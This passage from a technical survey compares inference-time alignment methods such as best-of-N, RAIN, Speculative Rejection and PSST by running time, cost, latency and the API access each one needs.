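These figures hold only if both options give equally good answers and the fine-tuned model costs no more to run. Neither is guaranteed, and the earlier comparisons suggest that a frozen base model often does worse than a version its developer has fine-tuned well. But a developer who moves to a new model has to repeat the fine-tuning, while they may be able to keep the scorer or rewriter. If they change models once a year, the savings from fine-tuning have to cover its cost within that year.

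### Running time

On the helpful-harmless data, Li and colleagues found that RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. They give no times for the smaller models. They observe that the overhead shrinks as models become safer, which makes sense because RAIN's search ends sooner when the model's first attempts are harmless. RAIN uses about as much memory as ordinary generation because the same model generates and evaluates the text. The alternative they tested, generating 500 complete answers, took 500 times as long as generating one.

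Those 500 answers would take less than 500 times as long as one if the model wrote them in parallel. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out that best-of-N takes about as long as a single answer when there is enough hardware to generate all the answers at once. In their tests, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 120 answers, so best-of-480 needed four GPUs, or one GPU running four times as long.

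Generating drafts in parallel takes some extra time even when they fit in memory. Geuter and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve problems in steps, with a reward model scoring several candidates for each step. A step took 0.83 seconds with four candidates and 1.82 seconds with 16, about 2.2 times as long. These times include the reward model's scoring.

The methods also differ in how long users wait for the first words. In ordinary generation, software can show each word as the model produces it. Best-of-N can't show anything until the model has finished all N answers, because any of them might be selected. Mudgal and colleagues argue that this wait would be intolerable for long texts such as essays. Blockwise selection has to wait only for the current block. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 20 seconds to see any of a 1,000-token essay with best-of-N. With blocks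 of 32 tokens, the first words could appear after about 0.6 seconds, plus the time for scoring.

A system that steers every token can also show text immediately, but it has to run the scorer for each token, so a 200-token answer needs 200 scorer calls, one after another. With 32-token blocks and four candidates per round, the scorer rates 28 blocks in seven rounds. Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorer was as large as the model that wrote the answers, so each scorer call in their setup took about as much compute as generating a token. A small scorer beside a much larger model would add relatively little. OPAD has no scorer, but the model computes every token's probabilities under two prompts, which roughly doubles the compute.

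Guided Speculative Inference saves time by having a small model write most of the candidates. With four candidates, multiplying the time per step by the number of steps gives about 15 seconds per problem, compared with 21 seconds when the 14-billion-parameter model wrote everything. This is the 28% saving Geuter and colleagues report. But they ran each model on its own GPU, so their method needed three GPUs instead of two. A developer paying for each GPU by the hour would spend about 9% more per problem. The method therefore mainly saves time, not money, unless the small model can share a GPU with another model.

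Geuter and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter reward model took up a significant part of the running time, and they expect a smaller one to save more time. Another option is to score only some of the candidates. If the software scores m of N candidates at random, it has an m/N chance of including the best one, or 12.5% for 8 out of 64. The loss in quality is much smaller than this suggests, because the best of any eight answers ranks above 89% of the model's usual answers on average. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) reports nearly full quality from scoring a small fraction of candidates, with estimated scoring time 1.9 to 8 times lower. Scoring only some candidates helps developers who already have a large collection of answers, for instance to build a training set. For a live query, it would take less computing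 not to generate the unscored answers at all.

Pan and colleagues note that checking finished answers with a filter adds latency, and that detectors with billions of parameters need a lot of memory, which has led researchers to train smaller detectors to imitate large ones. Filters can also block harmless answers by mistake. At an error rate of 0.5%, a filter would block 5,000 of every million harmless answers.

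### Stopping weak drafts early

Speculative Rejection (Sun et al.) reduces the compute best-of-N needs by stopping drafts early if they start badly and using the freed memory for better ones.

A draft takes up more GPU memory as it grows, so a GPU that can hold only 120 finished answers can hold the beginnings of thousands. The software starts with a large batch, for example 5,000 drafts. When the memory is nearly full, a reward model scores all the unfinished drafts, and the software drops a fixed fraction, such as the lowest-scoring half. The model continues the others until the memory fills up again. Once every remaining draft is complete, the software returns the one with the highest score.

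To see the saving, suppose that a model starts 64 drafts of 400 tokens each, and the software drops half of the remaining drafts after 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The model generates

100 × (64 + 32 + 16 + 8) = 12,000 tokens

compared with 25,600 for ordinary best-of-64, a saving of 53%. The risk is that the best answer starts badly and the software drops it.

Sun and colleagues illustrated the possible saving with 1,000 answers to a request for help with stealing from a bank account. They scored each answer after 256 tokens and again when it was complete. Stopping every draft that scored lower at 256 tokens than the answer with the highest final score would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and still returned that answer. Nobody knows that answer's early score in advance, so the method drops a fixed fraction of the drafts instead.

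In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B answered prompts from the AlpacaFarm test set. Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one GPU in a similar time. Part of this difference may come from the software, because Sun and colleagues built an efficient system for their own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function. They say the speed of that function varies between models.

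They also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with those from best-of-120. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Model | Best-of-480 | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 77.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 57.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% |

Speculative Rejection's result for the Llama 3 base model is hard to explain. The method is meant to imitate best-of-N with a large N, yet it beat best-of-3,840 by 20 points, even though increasing N from 480 to 3,840 had brought no improvement. Perhaps early scoring and GPT-4 Turbo both favour answers with a good opening, but the experiment did not test this.

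The gains were smallest for the instruction-tuned model. Sun and colleagues explain that it was already better aligned and wrote shorter answers, which left fewer opportunities to reject drafts. Most models in use today are instruction-tuned, so the base-model results probably overstate the benefit. The method is also designed for very large batches. With best-of-8 on one of these GPUs, the memory would never fill, so the software would never drop a draft. A developer would have to set fixed points for rejection instead, as in the example with 64 drafts.

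A later study on mathematics, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025), found that scoring the first third of the text was enough to rank candidates reliably. With 32 or more candidates, early rejection mostly saved computation and no longer improved accuracy much. The study used reward models that score the steps of a solution, which should suit unfinished text better than ordinary reward models do. Early rejection may be riskier for preferences, because in the AdaSearch results, scores for the first block were the worst predictors of the final score.

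### What access each method needs

A method can be affordable and still be unavailable to a developer who can reach the model only through an API. The methods differ in what they need from the answering model:

| Access needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Send a prompt and receive text | Best-of-N, BPO, URIAL, DRPO, GEPA, TPO |
| Have the model continue a partial answer | Blockwise selection, AdaSearch, QAlign |
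| Continue a partial answer and see the probability of the new text | RAIN |
| See the probability of a given answer | ICDPO, and the large model in Guided Speculative Inference |
| See the probabilities of all possible next tokens | Token-level Controlled Decoding, OPAD, SDA |
| Change the model's activations | SCANS |
| Change the weights | PPO, DPO |

Blockwise selection needs only an API that lets the developer supply the beginning of an answer, so it can work with some closed models, although Pan and colleagues conclude that methods which act during decoding can't. It may be expensive, though, because the model has to read the prompt again for every block. For example, if the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has four blocks of 32, with four candidates per block and a separate call for each, the model reads 16,768 tokens, compared with 4,000 for best-of-4. Unless the provider charges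 less for text the model has already read, this reading could cost more than the generation.

ICDPO needs an API that can report the probability of text the developer supplies. Its score depends on the probability of an answer with the examples in the prompt and the probability of the same answer without them. An API that reports probabilities only for text it generates provides just the first. Calculating the second takes a single pass through the model, with no new text generated.

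An API that returns only the few most probable next tokens does not allow exact token-level guidance, because it may leave out the token that a scorer would rate highest. A developer could choose among the returned tokens, but this would need a new call for every token and would rule out good tokens to which the model gives a low probability.

Access also affects how a developer can train a prefix scorer. CD-Q needs the frozen model's next-token probabilities during training, whereas CD-FUDGE needs only complete answers and their rewards. A developer with only an API that continues partial answers could therefore still train a scorer with CD-FUDGE and use it for blockwise selection.

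Commercial APIs differ in whether they can continue a partial answer, report probabilities for generated text, and report them for supplied text. Support may also vary between models from the same provider, so a developer should check the particular model before choosing a method. A method that only sends and receives text is safest for someone who expects to change providers.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and samples

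Best-of-N and prompt refinement both work through a text-only API, so a developer can combine them. But the best prompt for a single answer may not be the best prompt for several. Suppose that answers to prompt A always score 6, while answers to prompt B score 0 or 10 with equal chance. A is better for a single answer, because B averages only 5. With best-of-4, B fails only if all four answers score 0, which happens once in 16 times, so its average rises to

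10 × (1 − 1/16) ≈ 9.4

while A still scores 6. Selection rewards prompts that produce varied answers, provided that the scorer can recognise the good ones.

The best choice also depends on how expensive each answer is to generate. If we subtract one point per answer for this expense, A scores 5 with one answer, while B scores 5.5 with two, 5.75 with three and 5.4 with four, so B with three answers is best. If we subtract three points per answer, A with one answer is best.

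*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* gives a similar example for majority voting. One prompt leads to the correct answer 40% of the time on one question and 90% on another, an average of 65%. A second prompt does so 62% of the time on both. With ten votes, the first prompt's average falls to 63% and the second prompt's rises to 77%, because voting helps when most answers are right and hurts when most are wrong.

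The paper's algorithm, PSST (Prompt Scaling via Sequential Trimming), searches for the prompt and the number of samples together. With 20 prompts and up to 32 samples, there are 640 combinations to compare. The search works as follows:

1. The software divides its budget of training answers equally among a number of rounds, ten in this case.
2. In each round, it tests every remaining prompt with the largest number of samples still under consideration for that prompt.
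3. It reuses these samples to estimate the results for smaller numbers. For example, it can split 32 answers into four groups of eight and find the best answer in each group.
4. It drops the worse half of the combinations and starts the next round, until one combination is left.

The software does this for several sets of priorities at once, such as different weights for helpfulness, harmlessness and cost. It can reuse the same answers for all of them because the weights affect only how it adds up the scores.

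A shortcut is to spend a fifth of the budget testing prompts on single answers, then discard the weaker prompts before the main search. This saves money when the budget is small, but it could eliminate a prompt like B, which looks poor until the software can choose among several answers.

The researchers tested the method with Llama 3.3 70B on two preference tasks, two reasoning tasks and two artificial ones. Choosing the prompt and the number of samples together gave results up to 25% better than choosing the prompt first, and up to 50% better than optimising only the prompt. On one of the reasoning tasks, though, choosing the prompt first did about as well. For the preference tasks, they measured the reward-model score minus the cost of generation. The same kind of score was used to select the answers, so the results don't show how much people would prefer them.

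PSST found good combinations with as few as 5,000 answers, which would cost $10 at the price assumed earlier, plus scoring. The search can also send its requests in batches, and many providers charge much less for these, according to the paper. As with fine-tuning, the developer pays this cost once, but it is small enough to repeat the search whenever the model or its price changes.

On all these tasks, the benefit of more drafts fell sharply beyond 16. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also treats the choice of N as a trade-off between reward and computation, because each additional draft helps less than the one before. Going from one draft to two raises the average rank of the chosen answer from the 50th percentile to the 67th and adds $0.002 to the cost. Going from eight to 16 raises it only from the 89th to the 94th and adds $0.016. Extra drafts can also make the chosen answer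 worse if the scorer is unreliable. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that wrong answers scored lower on average than correct ones, but their scores often varied more, so wrong answers may get most of the very highest scores. It proposes using the scores of the answers drawn so far to decide when to stop early.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

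A developer with access to the weights can run best-of-N during training instead of on every query. In the simplest version, the model writes N answers to each of many training prompts, a scorer picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model to produce those answers. The fine-tuned model then writes one answer per query, which takes no more compute than usual. According to Sun and colleagues, this kind of training played a key role in the alignment of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

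At the prices used above, generating eight answers to each of 50,000 prompts would cost $800. If scoring and training cost another $1,200, the total would be $2,000, about what best-of-8's seven extra answers per query would cost over 143,000 queries. A busy service would soon save money by using the trained model instead, provided that the model imitates best-of-8 well.

BOND and BonBon are more elaborate methods with the same aim. They train a model so that a single answer follows the distribution that best-of-N would produce. The target is known in advance because best-of-N changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on N and the answer's rank. For N = 8, a perfectly trained model would be eight times as likely as the original to give one of the very best answers, and about one-sixteenth as likely to give a middle-ranked one.

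Imitation and selection can also be combined. If a model has learned to imitate best-of-8 perfectly, drawing four answers from it and keeping the best is equivalent to best-of-32 on the original model, with an eighth as many answers generated per query. Another method, inference-aware fine-tuning, trains a model to give good results under best-of-N. Riskier individual answers may help such a model, as they did for prompt B.

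This training requires access to the weights and fixes both N and the scorer, so it loses some of the advantages of a frozen model. If a developer later discovers that the scorer overrates long answers, they can replace it immediately when using best-of-N, but they would have to retrain a model that had already learned to write long answers.
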